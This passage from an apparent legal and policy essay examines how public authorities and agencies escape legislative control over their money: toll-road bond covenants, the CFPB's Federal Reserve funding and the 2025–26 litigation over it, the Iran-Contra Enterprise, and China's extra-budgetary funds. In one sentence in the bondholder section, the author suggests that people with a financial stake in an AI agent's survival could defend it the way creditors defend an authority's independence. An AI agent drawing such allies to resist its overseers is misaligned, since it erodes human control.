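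The New Jersey Supreme Court restored the governor's power over tolls in *Fidelity Union Trust Co. v. NJ Highway Auth* (1981), reversing the lower court by seven votes to none. The justices reasoned that the law had changed who approved the tolls, but that the governor had to follow the same 120 percent rule as the authority and act within a reasonable time. The legislature could even have abolished the authority and given its powers to a board made up of the governor and the treasurer. The justices seriously doubted that a state could sign away its right to reorganize its government. A bill in the New Jersey Legislature, *Assembly, No. 3392* (2003), proposed this kind of reorganization by abolishing the Highway Authority and transferring its work to the state's Turnpike Authority.

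An earlier case about the same road had gone the other way. The legislature had let members of the National Guard and Army Reserve use the Parkway free on their way to and from training. This cost the authority only about $27,000 a year, but the New Jersey courts struck down the exemption in 1970 and 1971 because it took away income that the state had promised to lenders. Across the two cases, the courts protected the road's income far more strictly than its managers' independence.

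New York's highest court gave managers more protection. In December 1974 the Jones Beach State Parkway Authority announced it would raise the toll on the Southern State Parkway, a commuter road on Long Island, from 10 to 25 cents. The oil shortage had reduced traffic, and the authority wanted money for repairs and for part of a $76 million rebuilding program. Drivers began to avoid the toll by using local streets. The state comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, reported that a 5-cent increase would cover running costs and the main repairs.

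In March 1975 the legislature passed a law restoring the 10-cent toll. Before any future increase, the authority would have to submit a report to the comptroller at least 120 days in advance, wait for the comptroller's published findings, hold a public hearing and reconsider its plan. It could then set the toll at whatever level it chose. Members of the authority's board and Chase Manhattan Bank, as trustee for the bondholders, sued to overturn the law.

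In *Patterson v. Carey* (1976), the New York Appellate Division accepted the review procedure because the authority still had the last word, but rejected the toll cut. One judge, Mahoney, would have upheld the cut as well, and noted that the authority admitted it did not need a 25-cent toll to pay its bondholders. The covenant seems to support this objection, since New York State had promised to protect the authority's right to collect revenue only "insofar as such rights may be necessary" to keep its agreements with bondholders.

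In May 1977, soon after the Supreme Court's ruling on the Port Authority, the New York Court of Appeals struck down the whole law in *Patterson v. Carey*. The court held that bondholders had bought their bonds on the promise that the authority would set tolls at its own discretion, and that "intercession by others outside the authority" was not part of the bargain. It also held that the law violated the state constitution, because it took the bondholders' rights without due process and because the legislature could not tell the comptroller how to supervise an authority's accounts.

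The authority had sold $40 million of bonds for the road in 1954, and only about $8.3 million remained unpaid. That debt was part of the reason the court rejected even a 120-day delay in a toll increase meant largely for new construction. The New Jersey Supreme Court later found this reasoning unpersuasive. It also noted that the New York law, unlike New Jersey's, did not hold the outside reviewers to the authority's obligations to its lenders. A law that puts tolls under supervision is therefore more likely to survive in court if it requires the new supervisor to meet those obligations.

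### Who defends an authority's independence

In all of these cases, banks went to court to protect an authority's powers or income. United States Trust held about $96 million of Port Authority bonds for itself and its clients when it sued. A trustee bank may also have a duty to act. Under the Garden State Parkway's 1971 bond contract, the holders of a tenth of the bonds could require their trustee to sue for higher tolls if the authority failed to set them as promised, provided the bondholders covered the trustee's costs. An authority that borrows in this way gains allies with money, lawyers and a direct interest in keeping its income out of the legislature's reach.

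These allies may keep fighting even when the authority does not want them to. In the Parkway case, the banks continued without the Highway Authority, which sided with the state and argued that the governor's veto did the bondholders no harm. The governor chose the authority's chairman and could replace him at will, which may help explain its position.

Bondholders want repayment, so they have less reason to object to a change that leaves repayment secure. The banks in the Parkway case accepted that the legislature could enlarge the authority's board from three members to seven, but Triborough's bondholders sued over a merger that threatened the security for their bonds. More generally, third parties who profit from a body's independence will defend it to the extent that they profit, and this could also apply to people with a financial stake in an AI agent's survival.

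### Keeping the right to change the law

A legislature can avoid part of this problem when it writes the covenant. New York State's *Agreement with state*, section 2669-a of the Public Authorities Law, gives one authority's bondholders the usual pledge that the state will not impair their rights. It also leaves the state free to "amend, modify, repeal or otherwise alter" its tax and fee laws and related appropriations, and does not require the state to impose a tax or make extra payments to cover the authority's debts.

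The same section forbids the authority to agree with lenders that such a change counts as a default, a breach that lets lenders use their legal remedies. Without this rule, an authority could sign a contract under which a tax cut put it in default. Legislators could still legally change the tax, but they might be afraid to. The Port Authority's response to the 1958 transit bill shows that an authority may well add terms to its bond contracts that discourage legislation it dislikes.

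The exception is narrow because the state still pledges not to interfere with the authority's right to collect its own rates, rents and charges. It is most useful for controlling an authority that depends on taxes or fees the state imposes, and would do much less to control one funded by tolls. New York State's *Agreement of the state* (2014), which contains the pledge to lenders of Triborough and the regional transit system, has no such exception.

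A state also has to reserve its powers before the authority borrows. As the New Jersey Superior Court noted in 1978, the governor's veto over the Port Authority's minutes raised no problem under the Contract Clause because it already existed when investors bought the bonds. They knew about it and could take it into account. Investors who dislike a reserved power can refuse to lend or ask for more interest, so keeping control may make the authority's borrowing more expensive.

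## Agencies funded without yearly appropriations

The Contract Clause does not bind Congress, so a federal agency's own income is protected only by the statute that grants it, which Congress can amend. Some agencies have still gone without yearly appropriations for a long time. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began operating in 1914 and funds itself.

Other agencies collect fees without gaining this independence. The Federal Communications Commission charges fees to cover its regulatory costs, but it can collect and spend only the amount Congress appropriates. *Self-Funding and Agency Independence* (Kruly, 2013) counts an agency as self-funded only if its money comes from outside Congress and it can spend that money without Congress approving its budget. Few agencies qualify, and most of them oversee financial firms. They include the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which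 insures bank deposits, and the National Credit Union Administration.

### Where the money comes from

The Federal Reserve has a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks, which act as banks for private banks. Most of its income is interest on the securities it owns, and it also charges banks for services such as clearing checks. Its largest cost is the interest it pays on banks' deposits. In 2009 it earned $57.9 billion more in interest than it paid out, but in 2024 it paid out about $68 billion more than it earned.

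These figures come from the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau May Continue to Draw Funds* (2025), an opinion by the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch. The opinion also describes how the Reserve Banks must use their money. They first pay their necessary expenses, including a levy that the Board charges them twice a year to cover its own costs, and then pay dividends to their stockholders. The rest goes into a surplus fund, which Congress has capped at $6.785 billion for all twelve banks together, and anything above the cap goes to the Treasury.

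The Board therefore sets its own budget and collects it before the Treasury receives anything. The levy continues even when the Federal Reserve runs a large loss. When costs exceed income, the Federal Reserve stops its payments to the Treasury and records the shortfall as a "deferred asset." It uses later income to eliminate that balance before resuming the payments. The deferred asset had grown to nearly $216 billion by the time of the opinion. The Federal Reserve can thus keep operating at a loss after an ordinary body would have run out of savings.

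The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, charges those banks fees and sets the rates itself. This frees it from Congress's yearly vote but gives the banks some influence, because a bank that dislikes the fees or the supervision can convert to a state charter and stop paying the agency. The trade associations in the 2024 case argued more broadly that the early Post Office and other fee-based agencies had to persuade the public to pay, and that people could influence an agency's behavior by refusing to buy.

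The regulator in that case was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the laws on consumer loans and other financial products. Congress created it in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. The CFPB gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than from fees on the firms it supervises. Its director decides how much it reasonably needs for the next quarter or year, and the Federal Reserve Board must then transfer that sum from the "combined earnings of the Federal Reserve System."

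Congress originally capped the transfers at 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. According to the Supreme Court, the cap came to about $734 million in fiscal 2022. The CFPB can keep and invest unspent money, although the director must account for those savings in the next request. Congress also barred its own appropriations committees from reviewing the transfers, and the director does not need approval from the Office of Management and Budget, the President's budget office.

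| Agency | Who pays | Who sets the amount | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | The twelve Reserve Banks | The Board | The Board's own estimate of its expenses |
| Comptroller of the Currency | The banks it supervises | The Comptroller | Banks can leave for a state charter |
| CFPB | The Federal Reserve | The CFPB's director | A cap fixed by statute |
| Federal Communications Commission | Those it regulates | Congress, in appropriations | The sum Congress approves |

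Congress could change any of these arrangements by passing a law. Without a new law, a President could change one only through whoever sets the amount, so it matters a great deal whether the President can dismiss that person.

### The President's gain

Lawyers usually explain independent agencies as a way for Congress to take power from the President. Kruly points out that self-funding undermines this purpose, because Congress gives up its most effective means of control. He starts from a 2012 note in the Harvard Law Review, which argued that self-funding shifts power over an agency from Congress to the President. An agency that answers to two overseers can play one against the other or try to satisfy both. If Congress no longer controls the agency's funding, the President's power to choose its leaders matters more.

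Kruly accepts that this is the first effect but argues that the note overlooked the rest of an agency's structure. He examined self-funded agencies for five features that protect an agency from the President:

- a head whom the President can dismiss only for cause, such as misconduct;
- a board of several members instead of a single head;
- a rule that balances the political parties on the board;
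- authority to conduct its own lawsuits without the Justice Department;
- freedom to send statements to Congress without White House review.

He found that self-funded agencies, as a group, have enough of these protections to be independent of the President in several important ways. He concluded that they are probably the most structurally independent agencies in the federal government, though not necessarily the most politically independent. In 2013, the CFPB had three of the five features. The President could dismiss its single director only for cause, and the agency could conduct its own lawsuits and communicate with Congress without prior approval.

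The CFPB and the Federal Reserve draw on the same pool of money, but the President can dismiss only the CFPB's head at will. The Supreme Court struck down the limit on dismissing the CFPB's director in 2020. The Federal Reserve's governors have kept more protection. In 2026 the Court refused to let President Donald Trump immediately remove one of them, Lisa Cook, although experts quoted in Law360's *High Court Gives Fed Independence A 'Fragile' Reprieve* thought the fight over the central bank might continue.

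By 2025 the CFPB had become the kind of agency the Harvard note described, with no yearly funding vote in Congress and a director who depended on the President. Its acting director, Russell Vought, also directed the Office of Management and Budget. In *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025), Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia observed that the clause freeing the CFPB from that office's approval now offered it "little independence," because Vought ran both.

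Any effect of self-funding on what agencies do is harder to establish than its effect on their legal position. In 2013, Kruly described the literature on the subject as relatively minimal and thought a full treatment would need empirical research. He cites two older studies of agencies whose budgets elected officials control. In a 1983 study of the Federal Trade Commission, Barry Weingast and Mark Moran argued that Congress can strongly influence an agency while appearing to do little. Daniel Carpenter argued in 1996 that budgets affect regulators largely by signaling what elected officials want. If both studies are right, self-funding removes a form of influence that would not show up in a count of budget cuts.

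### The case for a standing income

The senators who designed the CFPB deliberately gave up power over its funding. The Senate Banking Committee wrote in 2010 that funding independent of the appropriations process was "absolutely essential" to the CFPB's independence. It cited the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which Congress had recently made self-funding because the yearly process had exposed the regulator's predecessors to repeated congressional pressure.

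Some of that pressure begins with the firms an agency regulates, which may be able to persuade a few members of an appropriations committee when they cannot persuade the agency. Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, complained that Congress had often "held the SEC captive" by threatening to take away its funding when constituents opposed an important rule. Five former chairmen supported letting the commission fund itself, and Senator Chuck Schumer argued that it could then plan for the long term and keep up with changes in the markets.

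After 2010, Republicans in Congress tried and failed to amend the Dodd-Frank Act. Kruly reports that they then tried to deny some agencies the money they needed to carry it out, so the CFPB's designers had been right to expect an attack through the budget. But an elected majority also ordinarily uses its power over spending to try to stop policies it opposes, and a standing income protects an agency from popular opposition as well as from unpopular lobbying.

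Fees make a regulator more independent of Congress than of the industry it regulates, because a regulator funded by banks has a reason to keep those banks as customers. The CFPB's designers avoided this problem by having the Federal Reserve fund the agency, but that funding depends on the Federal Reserve's accounts and on the wording of one sentence in the statute.

### The case against it

Kruly calls self-funding "perhaps the ultimate weapon of legislative entrenchment," meaning that one legislature uses it to protect its policies from the next. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act almost strictly along party lines, and the Act's supporters had good reason to think a future Republican majority would weaken the CFPB. Senator Farley had doubted that one legislature could bind another in this way when he questioned the Port Authority's covenant. The CFPB's funding was a weaker constraint than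 the covenant, since a later Congress could repeal it without paying anyone.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, went further and held the arrangement unconstitutional. It objected to what it called a "self-actualizing, perpetual funding mechanism." In its view, the Appropriations Clause gives Congress control of public money and also obliges it to use that control to keep the executive branch within its limits. Congress therefore cannot give up the yearly vote, even if it wants to.

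The trade associations that had sued the CFPB defended this ruling before the Supreme Court. They added that the agency, not Congress, decided how much money it received, and they called the cap illusory. They also warned that if the arrangement was lawful for one agency, Congress could repeat it for every civilian agency, leaving no real check on executive branch spending.

Justice Thomas answered that Congress had fixed the amount by setting the cap, and that drawing less than the maximum was nothing new. The first Congress had often appropriated "sums not exceeding" a figure and let officials decide how much of it to spend. It had also created agencies that were funded from their own receipts and needed no new appropriation each year. Customs collectors kept fees and a commission on the duties they raised, and the Postmaster General used postage to pay for carrying the mail and for his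 own $2,000 salary.

The associations replied that customers could refuse to buy stamps, while the Federal Reserve could not refuse the CFPB. Thomas thought they had not explained why this difference mattered to the Constitution. It does matter for control, because the Post Office's income from postage depended on demand for its services and the CFPB's income did not depend on customers. The warning about every civilian agency also remains a policy argument, because the Court decided only that Congress may create such a fund, not whether it should.

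### A lower cap and a new reading

The 2024 ruling settled that the CFPB's funding was lawful. Less than two years later, the agency was close to running out of money, although Congress had not repealed the provision that funded it.

Trump said in February 2025 that he wanted the CFPB "totally eliminated." A union representing the staff sued on February 9, together with consumer groups, and Vought told employees to stop work the next day. After hearing testimony, Judge Jackson found that the agency's new leaders were trying to close it. On March 28 she issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to keep the agency running while the case continued. An appeals court partly suspended the order in April, and within days the leaders tried to dismiss nearly 90 percent of the staff. The appeals court then restored the ban on mass layoffs.

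Congress separately reduced the cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent in the summer of 2025, through the tax and spending law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. On the 2022 figures, this would have cut the maximum from $734 million to about $398 million. The change showed that a later majority can still cut an agency's income when the agency has a standing fund. Congress had to pass a law to do it, but it did not have to compensate anyone or win a lawsuit first.

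The executive branch then argued that the CFPB could not lawfully receive even the smaller amount. The Federal Reserve had been losing money since 2022, when it raised interest rates and had to pay banks more on their deposits. Within days of the 2024 ruling, Hal Scott, a retired Harvard law professor, argued in the Wall Street Journal that a central bank with losses has no earnings to transfer. Companies that the CFPB was suing adopted the argument. The CFPB opposed it in court that year, but under Vought it changed its position and asked the Office of Legal Counsel for an opinion.

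The opinion, dated November 7, 2025, concluded that "earnings" means profits, calculated as revenue minus interest costs. It relied partly on dictionaries, the way the Federal Reserve presents its accounts, and the history of the Dodd-Frank Act. An early bill would have given the CFPB a sum equal to 10 percent of the Federal Reserve's total expenses without saying which money it should come from. Congress instead named "combined earnings" as the source. The opinion inferred that Congress meant to limit the CFPB to profits so that the Federal Reserve would never have to deepen its losses to pay for another agency.

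They anticipated the objection that Congress wanted the CFPB to have steady funding. Profits had looked steady in 2010, they wrote, because the Federal Reserve had made money every year since it opened. Its profits in 2008, the worse of the two crisis years they examined, were more than 160 times the CFPB's first full-year budget of $242 million. So a Congress that wanted steady funding could have chosen profits as the source. But this also weakens the inference about losses, since legislators who had never seen the Federal Reserve lose money in a year had little reason to consider that case when choosing the word.

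The CFPB's own lawyers had argued the opposite in 2024. They said that "earnings" can simply mean money earned, and that the Federal Reserve Act uses "net earnings" where Congress wanted costs subtracted. They also said that a rule based on profits might leave the CFPB nothing to draw even in a good year because, as they understood it, the Reserve Banks sent their excess money to the Treasury every week, while the CFPB drew its funds every quarter. The Office of Legal Counsel replied that no statute required weekly payments and that the Federal Reserve could change the schedule.

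The CFPB could draw hundreds of millions of dollars a year if "earnings" means revenue, but nothing while the Federal Reserve was running losses if it means profits. Under the second reading, the CFPB would have to ask Congress for an appropriation, which the Dodd-Frank Act had freed it from doing. The executive branch could therefore have made the agency depend on yearly appropriations again by reinterpreting one word.

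### The director who would not ask

Vought told the court in November 2025 that the CFPB expected to run out of money early in 2026. The statute requires the Federal Reserve to pay the CFPB, and the Federal Reserve had paid every request, including those made during its losses. Judge Jackson found it odd that the CFPB, which stood to receive the money, was the one that had sought a legal opinion against receiving it. She wrote that the shortfall was "the intended result of the defendants' own actions."

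The CFPB's funding had no end date, which protected the agency if a hostile Congress failed to act. But each transfer began with a request from the director, so a hostile director could stop the money by not asking for it.

The director also had wide discretion over the amount. In a letter to Trump and Congress, Vought put the CFPB's need for fiscal 2026 at $279.6 million. A footnote gave $677.5 million as the amount needed to operate at the level he said the injunction required. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said that nobody had explained the difference.

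Jackson ruled on December 30, 2025, that "combined earnings" means everything the Federal Reserve earns and that refusing to request money would violate her injunction. According to Fortune (2025), she called the new reading a "transparent attempt to starve" the agency. Former Federal Reserve officials had told her that the question might soon be moot because the Federal Reserve's deferred asset had begun to shrink, a sign that it was profitable again.

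Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) argues that her reading conflicts with the statute's text and history and creates an unnecessary problem under the Appropriations Clause. The Supreme Court's 2024 opinion does not settle what "earnings" means. Justice Thomas described the CFPB's money as funds that would otherwise go to the Treasury, which some litigants took to mean profits, but he upheld the arrangement while the Federal Reserve was losing money. Even the Office of Legal Counsel thought neither point decided the question.

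Vought complied but said he disagreed. Banking Dive reports that he requested $145 million in January 2026, and the CFPB had received it by mid-month. He made another request at the end of March.

Two more courts then rejected the executive branch's position. On March 13, 2026, a federal judge in California ruled for three nonprofit groups that had sued over the refusal to request money. Orrick's *District court rules CFPB must continue requesting funding from the Fed* (2026) explains that under the ruling, the director must request funds and cannot decide alone whether the Federal Reserve has enough earnings. The judge also permanently barred the CFPB from relying on the Justice Department opinion, according to Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026). The Constitutional Accountability Center, which had filed a brief for current and former members of Congress,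 notes that he found the new definition "irreconcilable with the history and purpose" of the Dodd-Frank Act.

The third ruling came from Oregon on September 25, 2026, in a suit by 22 states and the District of Columbia. Many of them used the CFPB's complaint system to fight fraud and feared losing access to it. Judge Ann Aiken declared that "combined earnings" means gross revenue, before expenses, and that the Federal Reserve must transfer whatever amount the director finds reasonably necessary. She also held that Vought had violated the separation of powers by frustrating a funding system Congress lawfully created. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Vought* listed no appeal as of mid-November.

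In the toll-road cases, banks had gone to court to protect an authority's income because they had lent against it. The CFPB has no bondholders. Its employees, consumer groups and the states defended its income against the agency's own head. Their stake was in the agency's work, so a settlement that preserved its funding but ended that work would not have satisfied them.

Winning the argument over money did not guarantee that this work would be done. Jackson noted that the agency had kept many employees on administrative leave throughout the case. In March 2026, CFPB deputy director Gradler recommended further cuts if the courts lifted the injunction (*CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*, 2026). The plan would leave about 556 employees in a workforce that had already fallen from 1,723 to 1,174, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District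 Court* (2026). The agency argued that this was enough to perform its legal duties.

On June 19, 2026, the full D.C. Circuit declined in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* to let the plan go ahead at once. It sent the plan to Jackson to decide whether her injunction should change and kept the main appeal, which concerns how far the executive branch can shrink an agency that Congress has ordered to exist. A three-judge panel had ruled in August 2025 that courts could not review such a decision, but the full court set that ruling aside in December.

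Vought has since left. Mark Paoletta was acting director by late September 2026, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Maryland's *Attorney General Brown Announces Win in CFPB Funding Lawsuit*. All three rulings on "combined earnings" came from trial courts, so a higher court could still read the phrase differently. Congress could also end the dispute by replacing "earnings" with "revenues" or "profits." In July, before he left, Vought urged a House committee to further restrict the agency's funding and powers, as Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'* reports.

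## Money raised outside the budget without the legislature's consent

Congress chose to free the CFPB from the yearly vote on funding, and New York's legislature let Triborough keep its tolls. Officials have also raised money without the legislature's consent, usually after it had refused them funds or given them too little. They have no statute or bond contract to defend this income in court, but the legislature cannot take away money it does not know about.

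US law treats almost any money that federal officials control as public money. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act of 1849 requires agencies to hand money from any source to the Treasury unless another law makes an exception. The legal scholar Price (2026) argues in *Public Functions and Private Resources* that the Constitution would require this even without the Act, because if the Appropriations Clause covered only one bank account, a President could avoid it by opening another.

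Price applies the rule to powers that need staff and money, such as fighting wars and giving foreign aid. He excludes powers that a President could exercise alone. For example, Congress could abolish the office that reviews pardon requests, but in his view it could not stop volunteers from helping the President review them.

In 1877, after Congress adjourned without funding the army beyond June, President Rutherford Hayes asked whether private citizens could cover the army's pay. Attorney General Charles Devens advised against this, reasoning that donors would have a strong moral claim to repayment, so the government would be doing indirectly what Congress should have done by appropriation. In October 2025, President Trump said that a private donor had given $130 million for military pay during a government shutdown. Price thinks the legality of accepting such a gift depends on the statutes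 governing donations, but that no donation can release a President from Congress's limits on spending.

Less prominent agencies have tried similar methods. The Federal Aviation Administration wanted buses for Dulles Airport, outside Washington, so it waived certain landing fees for airlines that paid into a nominally separate trust fund, which then bought the buses. In 1984 a federal appeals court ruled that the fees belonged to the Treasury. Otherwise, the court said, the agency could "supplement its budget by $3 million without congressional action."

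Congress can also authorize agencies to fund themselves with this kind of income. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the FBI had to hand the Treasury everything it received in undercover operations, even an agent's winnings from a hand of an illegal card game. Congress then let the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration use such proceeds to cover the operations' expenses. Other agencies, such as the Internal Revenue Service, still could not keep theirs, according to a later opinion by the head of GAO.

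Many states let their police keep some of the property they seize, which gives departments a reason to favor cases that bring in money. New Mexico removed that reason in 2015 by abolishing civil forfeiture, in which the government takes property without convicting anyone of a crime, and directing the proceeds of other forfeitures to the state's general fund.

### How the Enterprise paid its own way

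In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, White House officials built an operation that could support Nicaragua's contra rebels without Congress's money, after Congress had voted to cut off that support. The contras were fighting the left-wing Sandinista government, and the CIA had supported them since 1981. Meese and colleagues list three steps, known as the Boland Amendments, in which Congress tightened its limits on this aid. In December 1982 it barred aid intended to overthrow the Nicaraguan government. A year later it capped support at $24 million. In October 1984 it barred the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department from supporting the contras in the coming fiscal year, although it could still provide $14 million later if the President asked.

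President Ronald Reagan told his staff to keep the contras together "body and soul." The task fell to Oliver North, a Marine officer on the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the President. Saudi Arabia had begun giving the contras $1 million a month in mid-1984 and later doubled the payments, for a total of $32 million. At first the money went to an account controlled by Adolfo Calero, a contra leader, who used it to buy weapons through Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, and Secord's business partner, Albert Hakim.

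In the summer of 1985, North arranged for donors to pay Secord and Hakim directly through Swiss bank accounts. The two men called their network the Enterprise. It now both held the donations and sold the weapons, so the contras could no longer buy from other suppliers. Over the next year it acquired cargo planes, a ship and a secret airstrip in Costa Rica.

The Enterprise depended on donors until it began to profit from a second secret policy, the sale of American missiles to Iran. Reagan had approved the sales because he hoped Iran would secure the release of Americans held hostage in Lebanon. In November 1985, Israel advanced the Enterprise $1 million to transport 120 missiles. Only 18 were shipped, which left more than $800,000, and North told Secord to spend it on the contras.

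From early 1986 the United States sold weapons to Iran directly, with the Enterprise as its agent. The Enterprise charged far more than it passed on to the government. *The Enterprise and Its Finances*, a chapter in the independent counsel's final report on the affair, gives the sums for that year.

| Arms sales in 1986 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Received from Iran, and from Israel for replacement missiles | 30.3 |
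| Passed on to the US government | 12.2 |
| Direct expenses | 2.1 |
| Kept by the Enterprise | about 16 |

The chapter treats the last sum as government money that the Enterprise held illegally, because the Enterprise had been selling government property on the government's behalf. The CIA usually agrees in advance on what a private company will earn as its front, but nobody had made such an agreement with Secord. Only about $3.8 million of the profit reached the contras. The Enterprise received more than $47.6 million in total, including donations and the contras' own purchases, and spent $17.6 million of it on weapons and other costs of the contra operation.

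North testified that William Casey, the director of the CIA, wanted to keep the Enterprise as a permanent means of running covert operations anywhere in the world without review by Congress. Casey died before investigators could question him about this. The Enterprise's financial records offer some support for North's testimony, since they show $4.2 million set aside for future operations. With these savings and its own income, the Enterprise could keep operating after Congress refused to fund it.

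### The officials lose control too

North and his superiors had freed the operation from Congress, but this also left them with little control over the people who ran it. Secord and Hakim took large profits from the contras they were supposed to be helping. The contras paid $2.3 million for their first shipment of weapons, and almost a third of that was profit for Secord, Hakim and two other middlemen. In July 1985 the partners had their Swiss financial manager set up a Liberian shell company called Defex S.A. Their real supplier was a Portuguese firm also named Defex, so anyone who checked the books would think the markup had gone to the supplier.

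They also took profits on a deal that lost money. In the summer of 1986 the Enterprise paid $3.1 million for a shipload of weapons that it never delivered to the contras. It resold the cargo, which ended up with the CIA, for $1.2 million. Secord, Hakim and a third partner shared more than $861,000 in claimed profits on the deal, taken from accounts that mixed donations with the proceeds of the Iranian sales.

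An official covert operation would have needed the President's written approval, notice to Congress and strict accounts. This one had none of these safeguards, and North said he did not know how Secord and Hakim had spent the money. The Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary* concludes that keeping the operations off the books gave the people who carried them out "the opportunity to commit money crimes." The contras also never received a $10 million gift from the Sultan of Brunei because it was sent to the wrong bank account by mistake, as the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported from the congressional findings.

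The money also affected policy. North left Hakim to negotiate with Iranian officials over the hostages, although Hakim openly hoped to make a fortune in Iran if relations improved. That gave Hakim a reason to reach an agreement regardless of the concessions. The resulting plan included a promise to try to free prisoners whom Kuwait had convicted of bombing the US embassy and other targets there. Secretary of State George Shultz testified that Reagan was shocked when he heard about it.

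By the summer of 1986 Congress was preparing to lift its ban and give the contras $100 million, so the government would soon not need a private supply network. The Enterprise's managers tried to sell the network to the CIA. They valued its planes, airstrip and supplies at about $4.1 million, and offered as an alternative to lease them for $311,500 a month, which would have brought in nearly that much in a year. North complained that it would be "ludicrous" to let the operation disappear, but the CIA was reluctant to associate itself with the network. Like the managers of the Golden Gate Bridge district, the Enterprise's managers looked for a way to keep their organization going as its original purpose was ending.

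### Exposure and prosecution

In the summer of 1985, newspapers reported that the National Security Council's staff was raising money for the contras, and congressional committees asked about it. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, assured them that his staff was obeying the law, and his successor, John Poindexter, repeated the assurance a year later. Congress had no appropriation to audit, so it could do little to check their answers.

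On October 5, 1986, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the Enterprise's planes and captured a crew member, Eugene Hasenfus, who said he worked for the CIA. A Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales to Iran on November 3. Attorney General Edwin Meese's staff then found that money from the sales had gone to the contras, and he announced the link on November 25, two years after Congress cut off the aid.

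In the criminal cases, McFarlane pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress, and the company that held most of the Enterprise's money pleaded guilty to stealing government property. Juries convicted North and Poindexter, but appeals courts reversed both verdicts. Congress had given the two men immunity in return for their testimony, and the courts held that this testimony had tainted their trials. Congress's effort to learn the facts quickly had made it harder to punish the people responsible.

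Prosecutors had to drop the central charge, a conspiracy to evade Congress's controls, before it reached a jury because the Reagan administration would not declassify information that North needed for his defense. On December 24, 1992, President George H. W. Bush pardoned three CIA officials and former defense secretary Caspar Weinberger, who had not yet been tried. The Independent Counsel found no credible evidence that Reagan had broken a criminal law but concluded that he had encouraged the officials who did.

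The Iran-Contra affair helped clarify the constitutional rule. According to Price, the House and Senate committees that jointly investigated it rejected the idea that officials could use gifts to get around Congress's control of spending. Otherwise, they warned, a President could raise private or foreign money for armies and domestic programs that Congress had refused to fund. But the committees accepted that a President may urge other countries to give money directly to the contras. In their view, the constitutional problem arose when US officials took control of the money and decided how to spend it, even if they did so through a nominally private company.

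Some scholars would allow Presidents more freedom to spend. Gregory Sidak argued in 1989 that a President may spend the minimum needed to perform constitutional duties, even if Congress has not appropriated the money. Price concedes that early Presidents sometimes spent money without permission. In 1794, while Congress was out of session, George Washington unlawfully used military funds to suppress the Whiskey Rebellion, a violent tax revolt in Pennsylvania. But he then reported this to Congress and asked for its support. Congress could still refuse to approve the spending, whereas North's operation depended on Congress not knowing about it.

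### China's second budget

Local officials in China raised money outside the budget much more openly and on a far larger scale. This mainly weakened the control of the central government, rather than that of the legislature, which approves the budgets the government submits. Central or provincial rules authorized many of the fees, but townships and villages also collected charges that no higher authority had approved.

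The practice grew out of a shortage of money. Under central planning, the government had relied largely on the profits of state-owned companies, which shrank as markets developed. Wong (2021), in *Plus ça Change*, reports that government revenue fell from more than 30 percent of GDP in 1978 to less than 15 percent in 1992. Local governments still had to pay for schools, clinics and welfare, so they made up the difference by charging fees and levies and earning income from state property.

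Rich regions got a disproportionate share of these extra-budgetary funds because they had more activity to charge for. Poor areas often could not pay their staff in full, and schools raised their fees. Wong cites an estimate that as many as 150 million rural children did not get nine years of schooling between 1985 and 2000, because there were too few schools and the fees were too high.

The funds were so large that people called them the "second budget," as Deng and Smyth note in *Non-tax Levies in China*. The National Bureau of Statistics of China gives official totals in *Total Extra-budgetary Revenue and Expenditure and Ratio of the Central Government*.

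| Year | Extra-budgetary revenue (billion yuan) | Local governments' share | Change in what the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 174 | 59% | |
| 1992 | 385 | 56% | |
| 1993 | 143 | 83% | Omits state companies' funds |
| 1996 | 389 | 76% | |
| 1997 | 283 | 95% | Omits funds moved into the budget |
| 2007 | 682 | 92% | From 2004, counts only money in special fiscal accounts |
| 2009 | 641 | 95% | |

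The recorded total fell in 1993 because the bureau stopped counting the money of state companies and the departments above them. They had held three-quarters of the 1992 total, according to the bureau's *Extra-budgetary Revenue by Item*. The revenue of government offices and townships, which the bureau still counted, rose from 98 billion to 143 billion yuan that year.

Estimates of the funds' size relative to the official budget also depend on what they include. Wong writes that in the late 1990s the funds rivaled budgetary revenue in size. The official tables show much less, with 353 billion yuan of extra-budgetary spending in 2000, or about 22 percent of the 1.6 trillion that the government spent through the budget. Part of the gap is probably money that never entered the tables, since Deng and Smyth found that local governments were reluctant to disclose all their resources. By 2009 the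 recorded ratio had fallen to about 8 percent, mainly because the official budget grew quickly.

### Bringing the money back into the budget

The central government first rebuilt its own income through a 1994 tax reform that gave it control of most revenue. It could then afford to replace local fees with grants. From 2000 it eliminated the charges that townships had used to pay for rural services, and from 2006 it abolished the agricultural taxes. Its transfers to local governments rose from 254 billion yuan in 2000 to 4 trillion in 2012, when they paid for about half of what county governments spent. Local officials had lost a source of independent income and depended more on the central government.

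The army had also run businesses to supplement its budget, until President Jiang Zemin ordered it to give them up in July 1998.

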